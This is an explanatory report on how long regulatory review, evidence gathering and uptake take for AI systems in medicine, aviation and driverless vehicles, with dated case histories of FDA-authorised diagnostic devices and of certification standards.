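The fastest clearances are often for changes to existing devices. A company that changes its own cleared device can usually file a "Special 510(k)", which the FDA aims to decide in 30 days, and one 2026 count put the median at 29. Some changes to AI models need no new submission because the FDA agreed to them in advance. Special 510(k)s made up 20 of the 159 AI clearances in 2024. The published median of 151 days is the wait of the 80th-fastest device. If all 20 Special 510(k)s were in the faster half, the median for the other 139 devices would be the wait of the 90th-fastest. The median wait for a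 new AI product with a predicate is therefore probably somewhat longer than 151 days.

### The FDA's list of AI devices

The FDA's public list of authorised devices that use AI had 1,614 entries in its 4 September 2026 update, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a consultancy's guide. The list shows 42 authorisations up to 2015, 235 in 2024, 335 in 2025 and 181 in the first half of 2026. Across all kinds of device, the FDA authorised 3,238 by 510(k), 27 by De Novo and 41 by premarket approval in 2025, according to Emergo by UL's *US FDA Issues 2025 Annual Report Medical Device Regulatory Activities*. AI devices therefore made up about a tenth of the 2025 total.

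These counts change because FDA staff often add devices to the list long after the decision. They find the devices by searching public summaries and product codes for AI-related terms, and the FDA warns that the list is not comprehensive. The study of 2024 took its 168 devices from the May 2025 list. The list now has 235 devices for that year, so the medians of 151 and 372 days cover about 70% of them.

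Radiology accounts for 1,230 (76%) of the FDA-authorised AI devices in The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026), and cardiology for 154. Of the 1,430 devices authorised up to the end of 2025, 1,376 (96%) went through 510(k) clearance, according to an analysis described in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* (2026). Premarket approval is the rarest route. Of the 903 devices on the FDA's list up to August 2024, RAPS (2025) reports 877 clearances and 22 De Novo grants, which leaves only four premarket approvals.

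Several large fields of medicine have few or no authorised AI devices. Up to the end of 2025 there were nine in pathology, six in microbiology and four in obstetrics and gynaecology, and none had gone through a psychiatry panel. Language models are also scarce. IntuitionLabs cites a review of 1,016 authorisations up to December 2024 that found no evidence of any. In 2026, however, the FDA cleared a triage product from Aidoc that uses a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks.

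Predicates help explain why AI devices are concentrated in radiology. The 2024 devices cited 141 different primary predicates, 91 of which used AI. The median predicate had been on the market for 2.2 years. Each radiology clearance thus gives the next company a recent device to compare its own with, while a company with an AI tool for psychiatry would probably have no similar AI device to cite. Predicates are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since radiology also has large archives of digital images to train on.

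### The cost of going first

In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Stern measured the disadvantage of being first to market with a high-risk device. She used FDA premarket approvals from 1977 to 2007 to compare the first device in each product category, such as coronary stents or silicone breast implants, with the next company's device. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation* adds that she linked the approval records to financial and ownership data on the companies.

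The pioneers spent 7.2 months, or 34%, longer in the approval process than the followers, which implies about 28 months for a pioneer and 21 for a follower. Stern estimated that a delay of this length costs at least 7% of the total expense of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Earlier studies of drugs had instead found an advantage for the first to apply. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* quotes her describing drugs as "a relatively homogeneous category of products" with decades of regulation behind them, while devices vary much more.

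Stern found that approval times were largely unrelated to how novel a device's technology was. Reviewers seem to have been slow because nobody had settled what evidence applicants should supply for a given type of device. Approvals became faster after the FDA published guidance for a category. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745 on Software* notes, in discussing her work, that the agency can write such guidance once it has handled the first applicant, which benefits later ones.

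The comparison does not show that the extra months were wasted. In an online discussion of the project, Stern (2013) said she made no judgement about how to trade safety against speed. She also said the result applies only to devices that won approval and were not later withdrawn for safety reasons. If some pioneers gave up because the process was too slow, the true penalty was larger. She agreed that being first on the market can bring commercial advantages that offset the delay.

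The finding implies that a new kind of AI model doing an established job should face little extra delay. A company that replaces an older network with a foundation model in chest X-ray software can still cite predicates, and reviewers can use their existing list of tests. An older technique used for a new job will probably wait longer. A chatbot that treats depression or a general assistant that proposes diagnoses across medicine would raise questions about evidence, such as which patients to test it on and what error rate is acceptable.

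Stern's 34% gap does not transfer directly to AI devices, because the devices in that study all went through premarket approval, in which followers must also prove safety and effectiveness independently. Followers under 510(k) do not have to, so the gap should be proportionally wider. The median AI device on the De Novo route did take about two and a half times as long as the median one with a predicate, although the two gaps are, by coincidence, almost identical in months.

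For a first-of-its-kind system, gathering the evidence may take longer than the review. *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices* (Rising and Moscovitch, 2015) examined 27 devices that met an unmet medical need and won approval under priority review between 2006 and 2013. The devices' main clinical trials took a median of three years. Most AI software can be tested faster than an implant, so the three-year median is more relevant to high-risk uses than to AI in general.

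### Europe's notified bodies

The European Union relies on notified bodies, private organisations designated by national authorities, to assess medical devices, rather than on a central agency like the FDA. Under its Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since May 2021, companies declare the conformity of low-risk devices themselves but must hire a notified body for anything riskier. The previous law put much medical software in the lowest class. The MDR puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions at least one class higher, so most medical AI now needs a notified body.

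The company works out its device's risk class, finds a notified body willing to accept it as a client and signs a contract. The notified body then audits the company's quality system and examines the technical and clinical documents. If satisfied, it issues a certificate, and the company can put the CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the EU.

European Commission surveys of notified bodies in the regulation's early years put the typical wait for a certificate at 13 to 18 months. Those figures are self-reported and cover devices of all kinds. Europe has no equivalent of the FDA's public record of submission and decision dates for each device, so nobody can calculate a median for AI devices. Even 13 months is more than twice the 151-day median for AI devices with a predicate in the United States, and close to the year that a De Novo takes. The longer wait makes sense because the MDR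 has no real counterpart to the 510(k). A company may rely on clinical data from an equivalent device, but only if it has sufficient access to those data, which a competitor has little reason to give.

Evidence that the wait discourages innovation is weaker. *Exploring Impediments* cites a survey in which 81% of respondents called the MDR challenging, but that figure does not show how many products they delayed or dropped. The review *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* describes a newer economic model in which patents keep running during the assessment, so a longer assessment leaves less time to profit from them. In the model, three extra years of protection for the riskiest devices would raise development effort aimed at Europe by about 13%. The size of that effect depends on the model's assumptions, and it is probably smaller for AI software, which rarely falls into the top risk class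 and depends less on patents.

The EU's AI Act will add requirements on top of the MDR. It treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if a notified body must assess the device, and it imposes duties on high-risk AI, including ones on training data, record-keeping and human oversight. The notified body is meant to check these in the same assessment. The duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. The Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and EU lawmakers have since backed 2 August 2028. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of these duties would no longer apply to them directly. A company that expects to seek its first certificate in 2027 therefore faces the wait under the MDR without knowing which AI Act duties will apply to its device.

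### Applications that drop out of the figures

Like the drug figures, the medians for AI devices leave out products that failed or that nobody submitted. The FDA's data show how many fail, at least for devices in general.

Of the 72 De Novo requests that the FDA accepted from fiscal year 2024, it granted 29 (40%, compared with 45% the previous year) and refused 18. Companies withdrew 13, and the FDA deleted 12, which it does when an applicant stops responding. More than half of the requests were never granted, so the 372-day median for AI devices describes only the wait of successful applicants. A company planning a first-of-its-kind product should also allow for a substantial chance of failure. Some unsuccessful applicants may have returned later with better evidence or a narrower claim, but their review time was then counted from zero again.

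Submissions are much more likely to succeed through the 510(k) route. The FDA reports a success rate of 95% for fiscal year 2024, but that excludes submissions that companies withdrew or that the FDA deleted. If those are included, the FDA cleared 2,886 of the 3,462 submissions it accepted, or 83%. The radiology office cleared 411 of 455, or 90%, so AI companies with a predicate probably do better than average.

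Clearance times also leave out uses that companies never submitted. A company whose software could diagnose a condition unaided may submit it to the FDA only as a tool that moves urgent scans up the radiologist's queue, because a predicate device exists for that use but not for unaided diagnosis. The records then show a five-month clearance, although the company has not yet applied for the more valuable use. How often this happens is unknown, because companies do not publish the claims they decided against.

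The empty psychiatry category has the same problem. The FDA does not normally publish refused or withdrawn submissions, so an outsider cannot tell whether companies applied and failed or never applied because there was no predicate device.

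## Dating the gap for medical AI, from first result to routine use

How much a device review of five months or a year matters depends on how long the other steps between first result and routine use take. Dates for particular systems can show this, and three tasks have a long enough history: detecting diabetic eye disease, recognising skin cancer and reading mammograms (X-rays of the breast).

The gap for each task starts when researchers published a neural network that did it about as well as specialists, even if another group later sold the product. Routine use means that software handles one in ten of the American patients it could serve, which is a low bar. If a system has not reached that level, the gap runs to 5 December 2026.

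### Diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina, and regular photographs of the eye reveal the damage while doctors can still treat it. On 29 November 2016 a Google team published a neural network trained on 128,175 retinal photographs. In two sets of test images, the network correctly identified 97.5% and 96.1% of the cases that needed referral, and about 93% and 94% of those that did not.

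A different group, IDx, a company built on research at the University of Iowa, won the first authorisation. In 2017 it tested its system, IDx-DR, on 900 patients at ten primary care sites, where staff with no background in eye care took the photographs. The system detected more than mild disease in 87% of the patients who had it and correctly ruled it out in 91% of the rest. According to RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN180001*, the FDA received the De Novo request on 12 January 2018 and granted it on 11 April, 89 days later. The agency had designated the system a "Breakthrough Device", which meant an expedited review, according to University of Iowa (2018).

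The evidence time was 13 months, counted from the 2016 version, which caught 96.8% of cases and correctly passed 87% of healthy eyes. Counting from the Iowa group's earlier version, published in January 2013, makes it five years. The 2016 date is the better starting point because the earlier version caught the same share of cases but correctly passed only 59% of healthy eyes.

Google's system ran into problems that had nothing to do with the FDA. When the company tried it in Thai clinics, the software rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images because they did not meet its quality standard, often because nurses had taken them in rooms that were too bright. Slow internet connections also delayed the results. A maker has to solve such problems whether or not a regulator asks about them.

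### Skin cancer

On 25 January 2017 a Stanford team reported in *Nature* that a neural network trained on 129,450 images matched 21 dermatologists at telling skin cancers from harmless growths in photographs. The team suggested that smartphones could one day bring the software to people far from any clinic.

Seven years later, the FDA authorised the first AI skin-cancer device for doctors who are not dermatologists. It was quite a different product, a handheld instrument called DermaSensor that shines light into a mole or lesion and analyses how the tissue scatters it. According to Innolitics' *DEN230008* (2024), which reproduces the FDA's summary, the agency received the De Novo request on 2 February 2023. It granted the request 344 days later, on 12 January 2024.

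The trial that the FDA relied on took up less than half of the six years of evidence time, so the full six years may overstate the regulatory burden. According to Rani (2024), the company spent 12 years and tens of millions of dollars on development and began enrolling patients in its main study in mid-2020. It applied about 31 months later. The other 41 months came before the study began, when the company was still developing the instrument.

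Earlier products had also given regulators and investors reasons for caution. Dermatology Times' *AI-Enabled Devices Equip PCPs to Provide Specialty Care* describes a previous device that left the market because its specificity was 10%, meaning it cleared only one harmless lesion in ten and led to unnecessary biopsies. Nevisense, which the FDA approved for dermatologists in 2017, has a specificity of 34%. DermaSensor's was about 21% in its main study, which found that it caught about 96% of cancers.

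The permission is also much narrower than the 2017 result. A doctor may use DermaSensor only on a lesion that already looks suspicious, in patients aged 40 and over, to help decide whether to refer them. Practical Dermatology's *FDA Gives Nod to Marketing DermaSensor for Skin Lesion Evaluation* reports that the FDA ruled out using it for screening or as the only basis for a diagnosis, and required further testing after launch in groups that had few melanomas in the original studies. The Stanford researchers had in mind a phone that screens people with no doctor present. That use is still unauthorised after almost ten years.

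Some of the regulatory delay in this field is not counted in review times. The older melanoma devices were in the highest risk class, where a newcomer needed premarket approval. FDA asked an advisory panel about lighter rules for them in July 2022 and issued its order on the change in 2026.

### Mammograms

In November 2018 researchers published a test of Transpara, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, on 240 mammograms. The software alone performed about as well as the average of 14 radiologists, and the radiologists did slightly better when they used it. The FDA cleared Transpara as an aid to radiologists the same month, roughly five months after the company applied.

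The evidence time is about minus five months because the company sent its study to the FDA before a journal published it. The publication date only approximates when a capability first existed, and companies with a product to sell often publish late.

In March 2019 the software matched the average of 101 radiologists at reading mammograms, and in January 2020 Google researchers reported a system that raised fewer false alarms and missed fewer cancers than the original readers of the scans. Neither result led American clinics to let software read mammograms alone. Federal rules require a qualified physician to interpret each one, and a faster device review would not change that requirement.

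Sweden had an easier way to use the same capability. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there, so the software can take over one reading and leave a human in charge. Researchers tested this on more than 100,000 women in the randomised MASAI trial, using Transpara to send low-risk scans to one reader and high-risk scans to two. Readings fell by 44%. In the final results, in January 2026, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women were diagnosed between screening rounds in the AI group, against 1.76 with standard double reading, which was enough to show that the AI-supported method was no worse.

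The Swedish trial began in 2021, when the product could already be sold in Europe. The screening programmes wanted the evidence for themselves, so even without a regulator they would have had to wait two years after the last woman's scan to count the cancers that screening had missed.

### The dates side by side

The table gives the three histories in months and adds diagnostic language models for comparison. For the language models, the gap starts in June 2025, when Microsoft first released results for the system described below. The last column gives review time as a share of the whole gap so far, which is the most that an instant review could have removed.

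| System and permitted use | First result | Evidence time | Review time | Uptake time so far | Most that faster review could remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye disease, diagnosis without a doctor | November 2016 | 13 | 3 | 104 | 2% |
| Skin cancer, second check for non-dermatologists | January 2017 | 72 | 11 | 35 | 10% |
| Mammograms, aid to a radiologist | November 2018 | −5 | 5 | 96 at most | about 5% |
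| Diagnosis by language model | June 2025 | 17 so far | none | none | 0% |

The mammogram figure is the least certain. American insurers have no separate billing code for AI reading of mammograms, so nobody has a national count, and the software may already have passed the one-in-ten mark. If it passed that mark after five years, review would account for 8% of the gap.

An instant review is also unrealistic. If the FDA had decided on DermaSensor as fast as it did on IDx-DR, the gap would have been about eight months, or 7%, shorter.

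Review looks more important to a company waiting to sell, because it is a larger share of the time to permission than of the whole gap between first result and routine use. It took up 18% of the time from first result to permission for the eye test and 14% for the skin device. The FDA also affects the time before review, since its requirements shape the trials. If it were responsible for every month before permission, regulation would account for 14% of the whole gap for the eye test and 71% for the skin device. Both figures are upper limits, since some of the testing and engineering would have happened without the FDA's requirements.

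### Why authorised devices get so little use

Insurance claims show that some of this software reaches few patients. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, searched American claims from 2018 to 2023 for AI software billing codes. Of 15,994,063 eligible adults, 8,272 had received such a service, or about one in 1,900. Annual use grew from 335 services to 6,939, but three-quarters of all the services were a single heart test, which estimates blood flow in the coronary arteries from a CT scan.

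That leaves 3,558 uses of everything else, including the eye test, over six years. If one in twelve of these adults had diabetes, about 1.3 million needed regular eye examinations. Even if all 3,558 uses had been eye tests, and use had since grown tenfold, software would be checking fewer than 3% of these patients. The eye test has therefore almost certainly not reached the one-in-ten threshold among them.

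The claims miss software that hospitals run without billing for it, which probably includes most radiology AI. They capture use of the eye test better because it has its own code. An earlier study by Wu and colleagues, summarised in *Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Radiology*, followed 16 procedures with AI-specific codes and also found use concentrated in a few products. Only the heart test and the eye test had passed 10,000 claims by mid-2023.

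Payment explains part of the gap. *The Evolving Regulatory Paradigm of AI in MedTech* calls financing the gatekeeper of clinical adoption. US insurers usually require a billing code from the American Medical Association (AMA) before they pay for a new service. Most AI products receive temporary codes, which do not guarantee payment, as *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* notes. According to *Reimbursement in the age of generalist radiology artificial intelligence*, the eye test and the heart test were the only AI algorithms with permanent codes when it was written.

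The eye test's billing code took effect in January 2021, 33 months after the FDA's decision. That wait was 11 times as long as the review. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, set a national price only in 2022, at roughly $45 a test. Medicare has paid hospitals roughly $1,000 for the heart test, which may help explain why that test dominates the claims. Hospitals can also receive a temporary supplement for new technology. *Paying for artificial intelligence in medicine* gives the example of software that detects blocked arteries in stroke patients, for which Medicare added up to $1,040 per stay.

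Even so, almost six years have passed since the eye test got its billing code, so payment cannot be the only obstacle. A clinic must also buy a camera, train staff to use it, connect the results to its records and find an eye doctor for patients who test positive. Pfeffer, Hoff and Shah (2024), in *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets*, blame small hospital technology budgets and the separation of regulators' and insurers' decisions. The claims data are consistent with money and infrastructure being important, since 89% of the patients who received AI services lived in metropolitan areas.

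Generous payment can spread software that does no good. In 1998 the FDA approved the first program for marking suspicious spots on mammograms, and Medicare began paying extra for such programs in the early 2000s. By 2008 radiologists were using them on about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. A 2015 study of more than 600,000 mammograms found that the programs had not improved accuracy. Slow uptake can therefore be a sensible response to weak evidence, and it does not always harm patients.

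### Tools that skip device review

Note-taking software, which listens to a consultation and drafts the record, is one of two kinds of AI that have reached doctors without going through the FDA's routes for medical devices. The Permanente Medical Group, a large doctors' group in California, introduced it in October 2023. Within ten weeks, 3,442 of its doctors had used it in 303,266 consultations, more than 20 times the number of AI services that Zhang and colleagues found in six years of claims.

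The other is the general chatbot. PBS's *AI in health care could save lives and money* cites an AMA survey in which 66% of American doctors had used AI tools in 2024, up from 38% in 2023, mostly for administrative or low-risk work. Patients use chatbots too. Fierce Healthcare's *Economic pressure, consumer behavior will push providers to speed up AI adoption* reports that 35% of Americans surveyed had used AI to research a health concern.

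The missing review is only part of the reason note-taking software spread faster than eye-screening systems. The software saves doctors time from the first day, needs no billing code and doesn't change treatment decisions. An eye-screening system gives a primary care clinic extra work for a small fee, and it benefits the patient and perhaps, years later, an insurer.

A fairer comparison is with unreviewed tools used for diagnosis, which spread more slowly. In a survey of about 1,000 British general practitioners in early 2024, some 15 months after ChatGPT's release, one in five used generative AI at work. Of those, 28% used it to suggest possible diagnoses, or about 6% of all the doctors surveyed. That is still faster uptake than the eye test had, though nobody had authorised or trained the doctors to use the software for this purpose. Models have improved a great deal since then, so current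 use is probably much higher.

### Language models that diagnose

The best-known diagnostic result of 2026 concerns MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that makes one or more language models act as a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, argue about them and choose which test to order next. The benchmark consists of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system, or a human doctor, starts with a short description of the patient and must request all other findings from a separate language model that acts as gatekeeper. Every test has a price, so the benchmark measures cost as well as accuracy.

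The paper appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the cases, against 36% for physicians with reference materials, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. A Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), adds that physicians without reference materials scored 22%, and that the system's estimated diagnostic costs were a third to a half of those of existing systems.

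This is a large lead in diagnostic reasoning. But the FDA authorises a product for a stated use, and the study leaves open several questions that an application would have to settle.

The first is how the system performs on ordinary patients. Journals publish hard cases because each has an interesting answer. Few of the patients in such cases turn out to have nothing serious, so the cases cannot show how often the system would send healthy people for scans and biopsies. Real patients also forget symptoms, contradict themselves and arrive with incomplete records, while the gatekeeper answers every question clearly. The physicians in the comparison were generalists, but specialists or teams usually handle cases this hard. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes.

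A regulator would also want to know how the system works in a clinic, including who enters the findings and whether the answer comes early enough to change a decision. MAI-DxO can run on different models, so the company would have to say which version it was submitting and what would happen when it replaced the underlying model.

What the maker has to prove also depends on who acts on the output. If the system only advises a doctor, the trial has to test the doctor and the system together, and the combination can do worse than the software alone. In a 2024 trial, 50 American doctors worked through written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors had evidently ignored or misused much of its help. If the system acts without a doctor, as IDx-DR does,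 the maker has to prove that it is safe alone and settle who is liable for its mistakes. IDx accepted that liability itself.

A study that *Science* published in April 2026 came closer to clinical practice. An OpenAI model diagnosed 76 patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel, a Boston hospital, using only the records available to the doctors at the time. It outperformed two experienced physicians overall, across three stages from triage to admission. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that "it works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department". The patients' doctors had already made their decisions, so the study could not show whether the model's advice would have helped.

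Researchers at Mass General Brigham, another Boston hospital group, gave 21 language models 29 standard cases in stages. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that all the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but did poorly at listing the possible explanations early on, when a doctor must decide what to rule out. A score for final diagnoses doesn't show this weakness. The researchers ran the tests during 2025, so even the newest models tested are well behind today's, and later models generally did better.

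The Medical Futurist reports that, as of September 2026, the FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI or a language model. Faster review would not have shortened the delay so far, because no public record shows that a company has applied to sell such a system for general diagnosis. Companies may be holding back partly because they are unsure what the agency would require, in which case clearer rules would help. Microsoft has arranged to study MAI-DxO on real patients at Beth Israel. Among earlier devices, IDx-DR took about 15 months from the start of its main trial to permission, and DermaSensor took about 42. At that pace, a comparable trial begun in January 2027 would lead to permission roughly between spring 2028 and mid-2030.

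### The claim of three to five years

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that healthcare AI with human-level diagnostic accuracy in research settings often needs "three to five additional years" before widespread deployment. They attribute the wait to regulatory approval, clinical integration and physician training.

Their source for this is a 2022 article by the economists Goldfarb and Teodoridis for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The article cites the small share of health care job advertisements that ask for AI skills as a sign of slow adoption, and discusses obstacles in algorithms, data, regulation and incentives. This is a reasonable case that adoption lags, but the article does not follow individual systems from a published result to wide use, so it is weak support for an estimate in years. The systems that matched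 specialists between 2016 and 2020 had not spread widely by 2022, so it was too early to know how long they would take.

None of the three dated cases fits the range of three to five years. The time from first result to permission was 16 months for the eye test, almost seven years for the skin device and about zero for the mammogram aid. For widespread use, the range is too short. Ten years after its first result, the eye test still reaches fewer than one patient in ten, and the skin device was still waiting for permission after five years. Three famous cases cannot establish an average, and the claim is only that the gap is "often" that long. But a forecaster who relied on it in 2016 would have expected wide use of AI eye screening by 2021, the year its billing code took effect.

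The range also combines delays that have different remedies. More reviewers would shorten the part that the FDA controls directly, which was 3 months for the eye test and 11 for the skin device. Uptake depends on payment and on whether the software saves its buyer work, and language models may be adopted faster than the earlier devices were. Many doctors already have a chatbot open during the working day and need no new camera or handheld instrument to use it. For those doctors, unsanctioned use will probably become routine years before the FDA authorises a general diagnostic system.

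## Aircraft and driverless vehicles, where the accepted test is the bottleneck

The FDA usually had a test it would accept for medical software, or could work one out during a De Novo review. Aviation regulators have no agreed test for a neural network in any function whose failure could destroy an aircraft, so a manufacturer cannot file a complete application however well the network performs. The United States requires no federal approval for a self-driving car that meets the ordinary safety standards. In Europe, a carmaker generally has to wait for officials to write a rule that covers the new feature.

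### How regulators certify aircraft software

Aircraft certification starts from what would happen if a function failed. *Formal and Practical Elements* (2023), a paper on certifying machine learning, describes how engineers break an aircraft into systems, list the functions of each and grade the severity of every failure. The grade sets both the tolerable failure rate and a "development assurance level", which runs from A for a failure that could destroy the aircraft to E for one with no effect on safety. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) puts the tolerable rate for a critical function such as flight control at one failure in a billion hours.

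No manufacturer can demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours by flying. If a system runs for n hours without failing, its failure rate is below about 3/n per hour with 95% confidence. Proving one in a billion would therefore take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. The industry instead certifies how engineers write the software, under a standard called DO-178C.

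The engineers first write down what the software must do, such as warn the crew when cabin pressure falls below a set value. They refine this into detailed requirements and record which lines of code carry out each one. Testers then write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests run. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both ways, and at level A they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the result by itself. If some code never runs, the engineers have missed a test, missed a requirement or written code that nothing called for, and must find out which.

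According to Levy and Perl, no recorded crash of a commercial aircraft was caused by a failure of software certified this way. But the method cannot establish whether the requirements are sensible. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, flight-control software reacted to a false sensor reading much as its designers had specified.

### Why a neural network breaks the method

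Developers train a neural network on examples, adjusting its numerical weights until it reproduces them. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain that nobody can link a particular weight to a requirement. Measuring how much of the code the tests run doesn't help either, because every neuron takes part to some degree in every calculation, so a single test can give 100% coverage. The FAA's *Technical Discipline*, a page on its machine-learning work, likewise states that assurance for such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

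Machine learning is a bigger obstacle to certification than autonomy. In May 2020 the FAA certified Garmin's Autoland, which can land a light aircraft by itself if the pilot is incapacitated. The FAA could certify it because engineers wrote the rules it follows and could trace its code in the usual way.

Researchers have proposed two substitutes for tracing. One is to prove mathematically that the network's output stays within safe limits for every input in a given range. This has worked for a collision-avoidance system with networks of 300 neurons, but Levy and Perl note that the computation becomes impractical beyond a few thousand. The other is sampling, for which Levy and Perl prefer a tool that feeds the network many slightly altered inputs, fits a bell curve to the network's confidence in wrong answers and uses the curve to estimate the probability of an error. On networks small enough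 to check exactly, its estimates were within 1% of the true values. At level A, however, the result would depend on the bell curve still holding for events as rare as one in a billion, which a sample of ordinary size cannot confirm.

The two main regulators also differ over what a company should prove. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing "learning assurance", a set of controls on the data, the training and the tests of how well the model handles new inputs. The FAA worries that a standard built on this idea will focus too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. It wants evidence of the model's precision, its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in input.

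For now, the FAA decides how a neural network can show compliance one application at a time. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its agreement with Collins Aerospace on a small network that recommends a cruising altitude. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is at level D. Collins documented the network's design, training data and test results, and the FAA accepted a method for showing compliance. The next maker of a level D adviser can copy that method, but it does not help anyone who wants a network to fly the aircraft. EASA will initially refuse any application that puts a network in a level A or B component.

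### Dates promised and dates met

EASA is writing general rules before it applies them to particular products. Its AI manager said in October 2024 that a first system to assist a human operator could be certified in 2025 (Dubois, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (2024) gave the end of 2025 as the date for guidance on advanced automation, which needs little or no human intervention, and the end of 2027 for the rulemaking. A second proposal was to follow in 2026 (Bailey, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025).

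The technical standard, known as ED-324 or ARP6983, comes from a joint committee that two industry standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, set up in 2019. The committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), show that in August 2025 it was working through about 1,800 ballot comments and aimed to publish in June 2026. The table compares these dates with the position in autumn 2026, using a conference paper by EASA (2026), Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) and the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*.

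| Step | Date promised | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First EASA approval of an AI assistant | 2025 | None among the AI activities EASA listed in September |
| EASA guidance on advanced automation | End of 2025 | Draft published on 3 June 2026 |
| EASA's second proposal, for individual fields of aviation | 2026 | Still to come on 10 September |
| End of EASA's rulemaking | End of 2027 | First proposal, of November 2025, awaiting replies to comments |
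| ED-324 standard | June 2026 | Draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026 |
| Worked examples for ED-324 | Mid-2026 | Draft, with a new target of 30 June 2027 |

The limited scope of ED-324's first edition matters more than its delay, since delays of six months to a year are ordinary for standards. The first edition will cover only levels C and D, and only networks that learn from labelled examples before installation and do not change afterwards. No regulator has published a date for accepting a network at level A or B. Nobody has defined a complete application for functions at those levels, so there is no point at which an applicant has gathered enough evidence.

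The FAA has promised less. Unmanned Airspace reported that the agency's 2024 roadmap included plans for a policy statement late that year, which would ask applicants to disclose their use of AI and discuss certification early. Companies would then know when to contact the agency, but not what evidence it would accept. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of US research that ended in September 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems.

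Small companies find it hard to wait. The Swiss start-up Daedalean developed a network that spots other aircraft in camera images and warns the pilot. Its partner Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021, according to Future Transport-News' *Behind the Scenes*. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* reported that the companies expected a certificate by early 2025. In August 2025, news came that another company, Destinus, would buy Daedalean. AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported that Destinus planned to use the technology in unmanned aircraft.

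### Self-certification and type approval on the road

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no federal standard sets how well a car must drive itself. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, uses cars that still have a steering wheel and pedals, so they meet the existing standards and need no federal permission. The states decide who may operate them. Arizona required very little, while California requires permits from two agencies.

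A carmaker that removes the steering wheel needs federal approval, because some safety standards assume a human driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can exempt up to 2,500 vehicles a year for each manufacturer, but this route has been slow. The delivery company Nuro waited about 16 months for the first exemption for a driverless vehicle, which came in February 2020. General Motors asked in February 2022 for permission to build a taxi without manual controls and still had no answer when it abandoned the vehicle in 2024. In 2025 NHTSA promised decisions within months, let Amazon's subsidiary Zoox demonstrate taxis without steering wheels, and announced plans to rewrite several standards that assume a driver.

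European countries use *type approval*. A United Nations forum in Geneva writes technical regulations, and a carmaker must show a national authority that a model meets them before selling it. Other countries then recognise the approval. For a feature the regulations do not cover, one country can grant provisional approval under an exemption in EU law. The other member states can then accept it on their own roads or vote on extending it across the EU.

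A new kind of automation therefore usually waits for a regulation. The regulation for systems that take over in slow motorway traffic came into force in January 2021, and the one for supervised driving, in which the system steers while the driver watches the road and remains responsible, followed in September 2024. In August 2022 the EU adopted rules for driverless vehicles that cap approvals at 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. In January 2026 a UN working group agreed a draft global regulation on automated driving that would require companies to present a documented safety case and report on performance after launch. The group sent it to the full forum for a vote in June. UN regulations take about half a year to come into force after adoption, so this one could not apply before about the start of 2027.

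### When the cars arrived

The fairest way to compare the regimes is to follow one company's system through both.

| System | United States | Europe | European lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford BlueCruise, hands-free motorway driving under supervision | 2021 | Britain, April 2023 | About 2 years |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised), including city streets | November 2022 | Netherlands, April 2026 | 41 months |
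| Mercedes Drive Pilot, which lets the driver look away in motorway traffic | Nevada, January 2023 | Germany, December 2021 | −13 months |
| Waymo driverless taxis | Phoenix area, October 2020 | None open to the public by the end of 2025 | More than 5 years |

Tesla's American date is the month it opened the system to all North American buyers, two years after the first customers got it. Tesla did not need approval to do this. NHTSA acted afterwards, with a recall in February 2023 of about 363,000 cars that could, among other faults, roll through stop signs. Tesla fixed the cars with a software update. In October 2025 the agency opened a new investigation into traffic violations by cars using the system.

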